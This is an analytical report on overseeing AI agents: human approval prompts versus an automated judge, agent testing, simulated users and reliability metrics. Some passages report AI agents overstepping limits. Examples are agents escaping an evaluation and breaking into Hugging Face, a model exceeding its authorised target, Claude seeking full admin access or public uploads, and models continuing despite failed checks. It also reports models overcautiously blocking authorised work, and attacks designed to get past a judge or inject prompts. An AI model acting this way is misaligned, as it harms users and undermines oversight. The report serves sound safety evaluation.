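Many developers also report often approving actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action this way. The share for each kind was lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

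Developers who carefully reviewed the assistant's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without much scrutiny, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used assistants, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve.

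These are self-reports from volunteers, who may not know how closely they read. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison uses real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all of them came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, scores a 7 for severity.

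Harm of at least that severity which the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The auto mode rate was lower at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so we can infer little from them about all sessions unless the safety systems flag both modes alike. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 50. If the systems flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,100 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic's post doesn't give the counts needed to rule this out.

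Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Those who follow this advice use manual approval for their riskiest work, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if the reviewers were better at catching it. Session length may bias the result in the other direction, because the assistant can work for longer in auto mode and so has more chances to do damage.

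The grading model could also miss harmful actions by treating vague permission as consent, as the judge in auto mode sometimes does. It would then record those actions as requested by the user and leave them out of the count. Human graders who didn't know which mode a session had used could check a sample for this error. Until someone does this and publishes the counts, the session figures add little to the tester study, though they are consistent with it.

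### Why the judge's miss rate varies so much

The worst result for auto mode is still the 81.0% miss rate (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) that Ji and colleagues reported in April 2026 from their independent test on ambiguous requests. Their 128 prompts covered four kinds of DevOps work (releasing and running software). In each prompt, the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not.

Other tests of auto mode gave very different figures:

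| Harmful actions | How they were chosen | Missed by auto mode | Did people judge the same actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | An employee refused them or somebody flagged them later | 17% | In some cases |
| 1,000 data leaks | Generated for the test | 5.7% | No |
| 1,053 dangerous commands | Inserted into testers' prompts | 11% | Yes, and they missed 86% |
| Apollo Research's attacks | Designed to get past the judge | 12%, then 7% after changes | No |
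| Actions on 128 ambiguous requests | Written to leave scope or risk unclear | 81% | No |

Some of the 52 real actions are in the set only because a person refused them, so the set favours people as much as the tester study favours auto mode. Anthropic wrote in its earlier report that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approve every action by hand.

Ji and colleagues had no human reviewers, so their test doesn't show that people would have done better. A developer who wrote a vague request knows what she meant, so she might refuse the wrong target as soon as she sees its name, or she might approve it without noticing. Human reviewers have the best chance of beating a model in cases like this, but nobody has measured how often they catch the mistake.

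Models can also err by holding back authorised work. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that models judging proposed actions in a test called SteerBench-Work did this far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

### People who do nothing but review

Reviewers in the Consent Ledger study refused 45% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and 76% with the ledger. The ledger's extra information helps explain the higher figure, but even reviewers with plain prompts refused more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers did.

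Two features of the study probably account for much of this. First, half of the requests were harmful, so a participant who approved everything would have been wrong half the time. Second, reviewing was the participants' only task, and their sessions lasted about 20 minutes, while each of Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in the middle of a coding job. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

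Reviewing actions with the ledger also took more effort. The average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 43 with the ledger, compared with 27 with the plain prompt. At the ledger's median of 33 seconds per decision, fifty approvals would take almost half an hour, so a developer would have to reserve that kind of screen for a few consequential actions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which people and a model were shown the same actions. The 113 participants, who lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

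Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. A second group, who decided only on actions that Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged as doubtful, blocked 53.9%. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, so every miss in the second group was an action that a person approved.

If the model had blocked the doubtful actions instead of asking about them, it would have stopped all seven. But it would also have blocked 3 of the 11 actions that the task required, leaving the user with unfinished work. Participants in that group let through 97% of the required actions. On this small set, the model was better than people at spotting overreach but worse at allowing what the task needed.

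Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, though. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider harmful and more than 80% of participants in both groups approved. Excluding that call, the two groups blocked 68% and 60% of the other unrequested actions.

Yan's third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action that overreached, they approved it two-thirds of the time. This group received about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that decided on everything, but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach. Reducing the number of prompts evidently isn't enough to make people refuse more.

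Users also rarely notice when a compromised assistant deceives them, according to Hossain and colleagues' summary of *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people.

### Supervision outside the prompt

A user who stops approving individual actions may still watch what the assistant does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let every action run automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the assistant stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

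Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of developers, where 65% said they stepped in because the assistant had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

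Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and the damage can still be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls through its developer service were irreversible, though a model classified the calls and often couldn't see the customer's wider system. If the estimate is roughly right, catching a mistake late is good enough for most actions, and approval matters most for the few that can't be undone. The tester study couldn't measure this kind of supervision because the dangerous command never ran, so even an attentive tester had nothing to notice afterwards.

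### A trial on people's own work

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) says no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests during development. Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results that Anthropic published alongside the tester study. The comparison between people and auto mode needs independent confirmation at least as much.

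A convincing trial would randomly assign developers to an approval method and follow them for weeks on their own projects. Researchers with no stake in the product would occasionally insert a harmful request, and code would prevent it from running even if the developer approved it. Some of these requests should be ambiguous, since a large test has already covered blatant ones. The researchers would also count the harmless actions each method blocked and measure the time it took.

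At least one group in a trial should have a good interface, with few confirmations, only for consequential actions, and the effect stated in plain language. Wang and colleagues observe that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format from which users learn least. A trial that used only those prompts would measure the quality of the prompt as much as the person's judgment. Another group could review only the actions a model has flagged, to test whether developers approve as large a share of them as Yan's participants did.

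The closer two catch rates are, the more inserted requests are needed to tell them apart. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, separating a catch rate of 60% from one of 80% takes about 80 inserted requests per group, while separating 85% from 89% takes about 1,100. With one request per developer per month, to keep them rare, the first comparison would take a month with 80 developers in each group, and the second would take a year with more than 90.

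The answer may also differ for customers. Someone cancelling a flight sees perhaps one confirmation per conversation, and it concerns her own trip, so she may read it far more closely than a programmer reads a fiftieth shell command. An airline could test this by recruiting customers for a trial in which a confirmation occasionally shows the wrong flight and code blocks the cancellation even if they approve it.

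## Can tests show that behaviour stays within limits?

After choosing gates, judges and confirmations, an operator still has to find out how the finished assistant behaves. Programmers usually test software by giving it an input and comparing the output with the one they expect. If a test of Olivia Gonzalez's cancellation accepts only the reply "I have cancelled reservation Z7GOZK.", the assistant fails when it writes "All done, your Houston trip is off", which is just as good. But a looser test that accepts any reply announcing a cancellation also passes an assistant that announces one without calling the tool.

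### How much repeated runs differ

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs at temperature 1. The tasks ranged from scheduling a design review with Bob to the request "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the model. The final replies matched word for word in under 5% of comparisons, even when the tool calls followed the same sequence.

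The study measures tool calls in two ways. Tool sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names, s and s′, from two runs:

1 − EditDist(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

The edit distance is the smallest number of names to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into the other. If one run looks up a reservation and cancels it, and another also checks the flight's status in between, the distance is 1, the longer list has 3 names, and the similarity is 0.67. Argument consistency compares the sets of field-value pairs, f and f′, that two runs supply at the same step:

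|f ∩ f′| / |f ∪ f′|

Suppose two refund calls have the same reservation and reason, but one refunds $200 and the other $240. They share two of the four distinct argument-value pairs, so the consistency is 0.5.

Averaged over all pairs of runs, agreement was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Part of the gap arises because the argument measure matches calls by position, so an extra call early in one run lowers the score for every later step.

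Argument consistency was lower on the four tasks with ambiguous requests (0.52) than on the rest (0.72), while the differences between models weren't statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that ambiguity matters more than the choice of model, but the paper compares the two effects on different scales. It reports the effect of ambiguity as a standardised difference between two groups (0.74) and the effect of the model as a share of variance (0.08). Converted to a share of variance, the effect of ambiguity is also about 0.08. The models did differ significantly in how consistent their tool sequences were, with Llama 3.3 70B at 0.71 and the others between 0.87 and 0.92.

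Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, also found that the wording of a request and the choice of model both matter. Rewriting vague instructions for assistants that operate a desktop computer raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a different setup, reached 61.2% with the original wording. Clarifying a request is usually easier than changing the model, so it still makes sense to try that first.

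### Are differing arguments harmless?

Yagubyan found that runs were correct 90.2% of the time where tool sequences were most consistent and 61.2% where they were less consistent. Argument consistency had no significant link to correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments "benign". Developers shouldn't accept that description for actions with consequences, because the amount of a refund, the account it goes to and the reservation it applies to are all arguments. In the refund example above, the score would still be 0.5 if both runs refunded $200 and only worded the reason differently.

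The scoring may also have made variation in tool arguments look safer than it is. It checked only some arguments, and only against loose patterns, such as whether an email mentioned 3pm and went to an address beginning "alice@". Differences in the unchecked arguments couldn't count as errors. The scoring also partly created the link between tool sequences and success, because a run had to call certain tools to count as correct.

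*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 classified 93.9% of 343 pairs of calls to the same tool with different arguments as contradictory. Contradictory calls aren't always harmful, since two different searches may find the same email. But the result is a good reason for tests to check a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Tests should require exact values for recipients, amounts and reservation numbers, and accept any reasonable wording in free text.

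### What a test can check instead

A developer can write tests against the record of tool calls. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that such tests work in any language, because they check whether the assistant took the right action, not how it phrased the answer. They work poorly for tasks with several acceptable routes, because a test that requires one order of calls will reject good runs.

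Checking the final state avoids this. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) counts a travel task as successful if the reservation is confirmed and the passenger is correct, whatever steps the assistant took. But as with τ-bench's scoring, a run can pass even if the assistant skipped a required confirmation.

For limits, the most useful tests check properties that must hold in every run, whatever the customer wants. The airline might require that:

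- nobody cancels a trip that is partly flown;
- refunds on a ticket never total more than the customer paid;
- the assistant opens only reservations that belong to the logged-in customer;
- the customer's approval comes before every change.

Code can check the first three on any conversation, including real ones where nobody has written down the right answer. The fourth may need a judge, unless the customer approves by pressing a button.

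The developer can also reword a request and check that the final state stays the same, a method called metamorphic testing. Gupta used it on 20 tasks with two older models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, or 14 more failures in 160 runs, when the requests included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The test set also needs changes that should alter the action, such as "cancel it unless there's a fee", because otherwise an assistant that ignores the details of a request could pass. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) includes a control of this kind alongside its seven harmless changes.

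### Breaking the tools on purpose

Tests usually run on tools that work. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed software between assistants and their tools to return errors, wrong values or nothing. They based the mix of faults on public bug reports for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. On 25 tasks, the faults cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of two open models kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. More than 90% of the faults were permanent, so this was a stress test and not an estimate of performance in ordinary use.

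In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the assistant gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from its tools, and in 17 of those it called no tool. A test that checked only the reply might pass these 27 runs.

If an airline's assistant issues a refund but the confirmation never arrives, it has to decide whether to try again. Xu (2026) tested this problem on simulated support tickets and alerts in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. When the response was lost or late, simple setups repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. A more complete setup never repeated it. This setup gave each action a fixed identifier, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, and looked up whether an interrupted action had taken effect. When Xu switched off the lookup, nothing ran twice, but whenever a crash followed an action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

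A developer can make other deliberate changes, such as removing a tool, giving a tool a misleading description or swapping the model (*AgentAssay*, 2026).

### Simulated customers

As in τ-bench, a model usually plays the customer in these tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the 165 original τ-bench tasks. The assistant, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to change approach politely when the assistant got something wrong, whereas a real customer might demand that it waive the fee.

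These differences probably matter even more for testing limits than for measuring success rates. An assistant is most likely to bend a fare rule for a customer who keeps insisting, so tests with agreeable customers may undercount violations. The study didn't measure this.

Simulated customers can also make an assistant look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) sorted τ-bench retail tasks by how often an assistant using GPT-4o succeeded with simulated customers. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of the difference between simulated and human results is chance, because the sorting relied on five runs per task. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer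 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who changes the simulated customer between tests of two versions of an assistant could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the assistant.

Simulated customers appear very reliable in other studies. Reviewers for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found serious customer errors in only 4 of 194 conversations, and those for *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found 4 wrong replies among 312. The two sets of results are compatible, because these reviewers mainly looked for replies that departed from the task or from what the customer was supposed to know. A simulated customer can avoid those errors and still be much easier to deal with than a person.

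Checking the simulated customer is difficult too. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing evaluation methods each detected only five or six. Simulated users told to accept broken work even got higher combined scores from these methods than normal ones did. The team's own method detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

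Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. This is a reasonable compromise. For an airline, the smaller set should include tasks in which people try to talk the assistant out of its rules.

### Errors in the grading

A model can also grade the conversations. *VitaBench* (2025) reports 95% accuracy for its grader, which is far too low for measuring rare violations. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations break the policy, and the grader misjudges 5% of the violations and 5% of the harmless conversations. It will flag about 9 real violations and 500 harmless conversations, so the apparent violation rate is 5.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. People can review the flagged conversations to remove the false alarms. They should also read a random sample of the rest to check for violations the grader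 missed.

Comparing the database with an expected state is more repeatable, but the result often conflicts with customers' opinions. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either the check or the customer can be wrong. A customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids, but that run should still fail. The expected state may also leave out a legitimate alternative, and the check can't detect whether a customer gave up in frustration. An operator needs both the check and customers' judgements, and should report them separately.

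### Replaying old conversations after a change

Developers can use recorded conversations as test cases instead of inventing new ones. If the model or prompt has changed, they can feed the recorded tool results to the new version and compare its decisions with the old ones, as *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes. If a gate or tool has changed, they can run the new code on the model's recorded call.

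Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, built software for the second case. In one example, a trading assistant sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the user wanted to sell about $1,000 worth. The test replays the model's original call and passes only if the new code blocks the sale. On six incidents like this, every test rejected the faulty code and accepted the corrected code. A test that also replayed the tool's old result couldn't distinguish the two versions, because the new code never ran.

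Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. For 110 of these, no test built from the six recordings could have detected the change, because each recording contains a single input. A recorded order for 1,000 shares, for example, can't show whether a cap works just above its limit. The incidents were also small and used fixed model outputs, so they show that the method works, but not how many faults it would find in a real product.

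Replaying a recorded conversation is harder when the model changes, because the new version may ask the customer something that the old one didn't. The recording then contains no answer, and a simulated customer has to take over.

Even a small edit to the prompt calls for a full retest. *CASPER* (2026) examined changes to a programming assistant by dividing its test tasks into 52 groups. One prompt edit, which mainly reworded the instructions for submitting finished work, made results worse in 28 groups, and one change of model made them worse in 13. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that developers keep a fixed set of important cases and past failures, run it after every change to the model or prompt, and then accept the change or roll it back.

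### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Running both versions on the same tasks prevents an easier set from flattering one of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran each task three times per version and called it reliably solved if all three runs succeeded. Let b be the number of tasks that become reliable with the new version and c the number that stop being reliable. McNemar's test uses

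χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If a new prompt makes 15 airline tasks reliable and 3 unreliable, the value is 144 / 18, or 8. A second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compares the number of successful runs on each task, so it also picks up an improvement from one success in three to two.

In these comparisons, reliability shifted after changes that developers might not expect to matter. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the number of tasks Claude completed reliably by a net 20. Setting the temperature to zero and removing batch effects lowered that number by 20 for one open model but raised it by 20 and 19 for two others.

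A significant net gain isn't enough to approve a release. If the assistant now sends a refund to the wrong account in one of the three tasks that got worse, better handling of 15 seat changes doesn't make up for it. The developer should read every regression and treat a broken limit as a reason to stop the release, whatever the average result.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the assistant completes 300 test runs without a violation. If each use has a probability p of a violation, the chance of 300 clean independent runs is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

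p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the test bounds the rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 uses would still produce about 100 violations. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show it. For n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n:

| Clean independent runs | Upper bound | Violations this permits in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
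| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent samples of real use. Six runs of each of 50 tasks are not. If an assistant handles a task correctly once, it will probably do so again, and the repeats reveal nothing about requests that aren't in the set. A standard correction for m runs per task is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

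where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 86 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3.4%. If all six runs of a task always end the same way, they are worth 50, and the bound is nearly 6%. Xu's experiment is an extreme case, with 7,513 trials on each of two platforms that all reused the same 96 model responses. Repeated runs are still the right way to measure consistency, as pass^k does, but a developer who wants a tighter bound on violations needs more varied tasks.

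Real use also contains a different mix of requests from the test set. Suppose the assistant breaks the policy in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and in 20% of those where the customer lies about the booking time. If 1% of customers lie, the overall rate is about 0.3%, and two-thirds of the violations come from a group that the test set may leave out. People also differ in how they write. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. An attacker will search for a request that works, so the average violation rate among ordinary customers is a poor measure of how well the assistant resists attacks.

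### Release on test results, or only with enforcement?

Some developers would release an assistant once it passes a good set of tests. They can fairly argue that no product is free of faults and that many rules can't be turned into gates. Only a test can show whether the assistant gives sound advice about baggage or cancels the right one of two permitted trips. Their case is strong when violations cost little. If each violation costs $20, a 1% violation rate costs at most $2,000 over 10,000 uses, which the operator may well accept.

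Supporters of enforcement reply that no practical amount of testing can rule out rare failures. If each failure involves a $5,000 payment, the same 1% failure rate could cost $500,000, and showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 varied conversations for each new version. They prefer a gate, which checks authorisation in code before every action. In Xu's experiment, the setup without an authorisation check carried out all 100 unauthorised actions, and the setups with one carried out none. On their own, 100 trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below about 3%. The code gives a better reason for confidence, because an engineer can read it and confirm that no action can bypass the check.

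When code can check a limit and breaking it would be serious, enforcing it in code is better than relying on tests alone. Tests are still needed, since a gate can contain the wrong rule, but they become much easier. A developer can call the cancellation gate directly with a reservation booked 23 hours ago and another booked 25 hours ago, without running a model or repeating the test. How much enforcement slows the system depends on how much the developer adds. Xu's simplest authorisation check caused no measurable slowdown. The full system, with its durable records and recovery, ran at about one-seventh of the basic speed, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it couldn't write its records.

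### Continuing the test after release

For limits that code can't enforce, the operator can extend the test into real use while keeping the possible damage small. An airline might proceed like this:

1. Run the new version on copies of real messages, with its tools unable to change anything, and have staff compare its proposed actions with what the current version did.
2. Give it 1% of live conversations, with low caps on refunds and a quick way to switch back.
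3. Check every conversation against the fixed properties, and have people read a random sample.
4. Increase the share only after a number of clean conversations that the airline chose in advance.
5. If the assistant breaks a serious limit, switch back, add the conversation to the replay tests and start the count again after the fix.

If the airline has 10,000 conversations a day, a 1% sample provides 100 a day, so it takes a month to collect the 3,000 needed to bound the violation rate at 0.1%. This bound means more than one from a test set because the sample contains real requests in their real proportions. But it covers only violations that somebody would have noticed. If the checks detect half of all violations, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Watching for error messages isn't enough, because silent violations don't produce any.

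Yagubyan suggests a monitor that compares only the first two tool calls of each run with a reference and sends unusual runs for review. About 60% of the differences between runs began in those two steps. However, even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so the first two made up most of a typical run. The monitor would also miss a refund of the wrong amount if the assistant called the usual tools in the usual order. It can help staff choose which conversations to read, but every conversation still needs the checks on amounts, recipients and final state.

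The evidence also goes out of date. A new model, a rewritten prompt or a change in the fare rules can alter the violation rate, and so can a holiday season that brings different customers. The airline should restart its count after each change it makes, and keep the random sample going even when it has changed nothing.

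## Do more capable models need fewer limits?

An airline that moves its assistant to a new model and counts fewer violations may wonder whether it still needs every gate, judge and confirmation it built for the old one. Companies that train models make the best case for removing some of these checks. A fixed rule covers only the situations its writer foresaw. The provenance rule for Slack, for example, stopped the assistant from opening a link Bob had posted, even when the user asked for a summary of Bob's article. A good model infers that the request covers opening the link. Training can also improve behaviour with every tool, including those for which nobody has written a rule.

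OpenAI takes this view of its own models. It calls alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) its "primary lever" for prevention, though it also monitors its models broadly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, reports results from a new test inspired by an incident in which the company's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

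Checks also take time. Anthropic says that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more proposed code changes, though this may be because the most productive programmers adopted it first. Auto mode also includes a judge, so the figure supports replacing permission prompts with a faster check more than it supports having no check.

### Resistance to planted instructions

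The best evidence for relying on the model comes from prompt injection tests. The Trajectory Labs test, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Without a judge, 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded, compared with 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the Claude figure covers the three models tested with auto mode (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), that is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The Claude models without a judge also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer on, so an operator worried about injection may gain more from changing the model than from adding a judge.

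These results are impressive, but the failure rate could be higher in practice. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who can practise on the current one will probably do better. Also, if repeating a scenario provides no new evidence, a model with no failures in 72 scenarios could still fail on about 4% of new ones.

Resistance to planted text doesn't stop an assistant from doing harm when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic describes three such actions that auto mode stopped within the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access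 to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should measure reliability separately from capability. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 research problems from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling, and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. They left out 24 airline tasks with known errors. They ran each model five times on every task and also tested it with reworded requests, simulated tool failures and changed data formats.

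The twelve metrics cover four dimensions. Consistency measures whether repeated runs give similar results, and robustness measures whether performance holds up when wording or conditions change. Predictability measures whether the assistant's stated confidence matches its results. Safety combines how often the assistant breaks a rule with how much harm results.

Outcome consistency for one task is

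(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and an even split would score 0.

The predictability score uses the assistant's own estimate c of the probability that it succeeded, and the actual result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

1 − average of (c − y)²

An assistant that claims 90% confidence contributes 0.99 to the average if it succeeded and 0.19 if it failed.

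The safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

with severity set at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Medium violations in 10% of tasks give a score of 0.95. So do high-severity violations in 5% of tasks, which an operator might find far worse. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions.

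Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's online table of results, gives these averages over the two benchmarks:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Range across 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% | 16.7–80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69–0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.84–0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69–0.87 |
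| Safety | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.77–1.00 |

Accuracy more than quadrupled between these two models, while overall reliability rose by about a fifth. Part of this difference arises because reliability started much closer to its maximum. GPT-5.5 closed 65% of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and a perfect score, and 48% of the same gap in reliability. Measured this way, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller. The comparison also exaggerates two years of progress on both measures, because Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model.

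The flat result for consistency also needs careful interpretation. If a model goes from succeeding in none of five runs of a task to succeeding in four, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, even though users would call that progress. This probably helps explain why Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.80 on that metric and GPT-5.5 only 0.71. A low score still matters to operators, because they can't tell in advance which refund in five will go wrong.

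Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Their newest results support this. They again found small reliability gains on the airline tasks, while on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. For these results, the group added those two models and two newer Gemini models, corrected its consistency formula and blocked ways for assistants to find GAIA's answers. The tests don't include GPT-6 Astra or any other model released after May 2026.

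### Knowing when to ask, and doing less damage

Newer models estimate their overall success rate better. But on the airline tasks, most models' confidence didn't indicate which answers were right, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to tell. An assistant can know that it fails one time in five without knowing when, so it may not ask for help when it is likely to make a mistake. A rule based on the action, such as asking before every payment over $100, doesn't depend on the assistant recognizing its likely mistakes.

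The study's safety results are its strongest evidence for fewer limits. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in about a third of tasks and GPT-5.5 in about 4%. On the airline tasks alone, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule 64% of the time, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*. But GPT-5.5's violations were only slightly less severe, averaging 0.55 compared with 0.60 for Claude 3 Haiku, and both averages were a little above the value for a medium violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models. GPT-4o judged what counted as a violation and how serious it was, so differences of a few points may be grading errors.

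### Correct warnings that models ignore

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether current models stop when they should. It gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 97 tasks from industrial quality control. At certain points, the data determine whether the assistant may continue. For example, before it analyses variation in a product, it has to check the measuring gauge. If the gauge contributes more than 30% of the variation, or can't distinguish at least five categories, the analysis is invalid and the assistant should stop or take another route. For 40 of these points, the benchmark has matching datasets that make continuing right in one version and wrong in the other.

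On their first attempts, the models chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% when they should not have continued. They often had the information they needed. In 272 decisions where continuing was wrong, the model had reported the correct result of the check, but it took the right route in only 71. In 174 of the other 201, the failed check appears in the record before the forbidden analysis. An airline assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it looked up a reservation, saw that the first flight had departed, and cancelled the trip anyway.

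The 19% figure may make the models look worse than they are in use. The scoring counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the final report discards it. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the models estimated that 47% relied on invalid evidence when the assistant should have stopped. On the audited tasks, the gap between the two kinds of decision shrank from 73 percentage points under the strict scoring to 25 under the experts' judgement. The default instructions also didn't tell the models that stopping early could count as completing the task.

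Adding that permission helped some models stop when they should, but it also reduced the useful work they did. GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. So a model's own caution can block legitimate work, just as an outside check can. The other 12 models stayed below 50% correct when they should have stopped.

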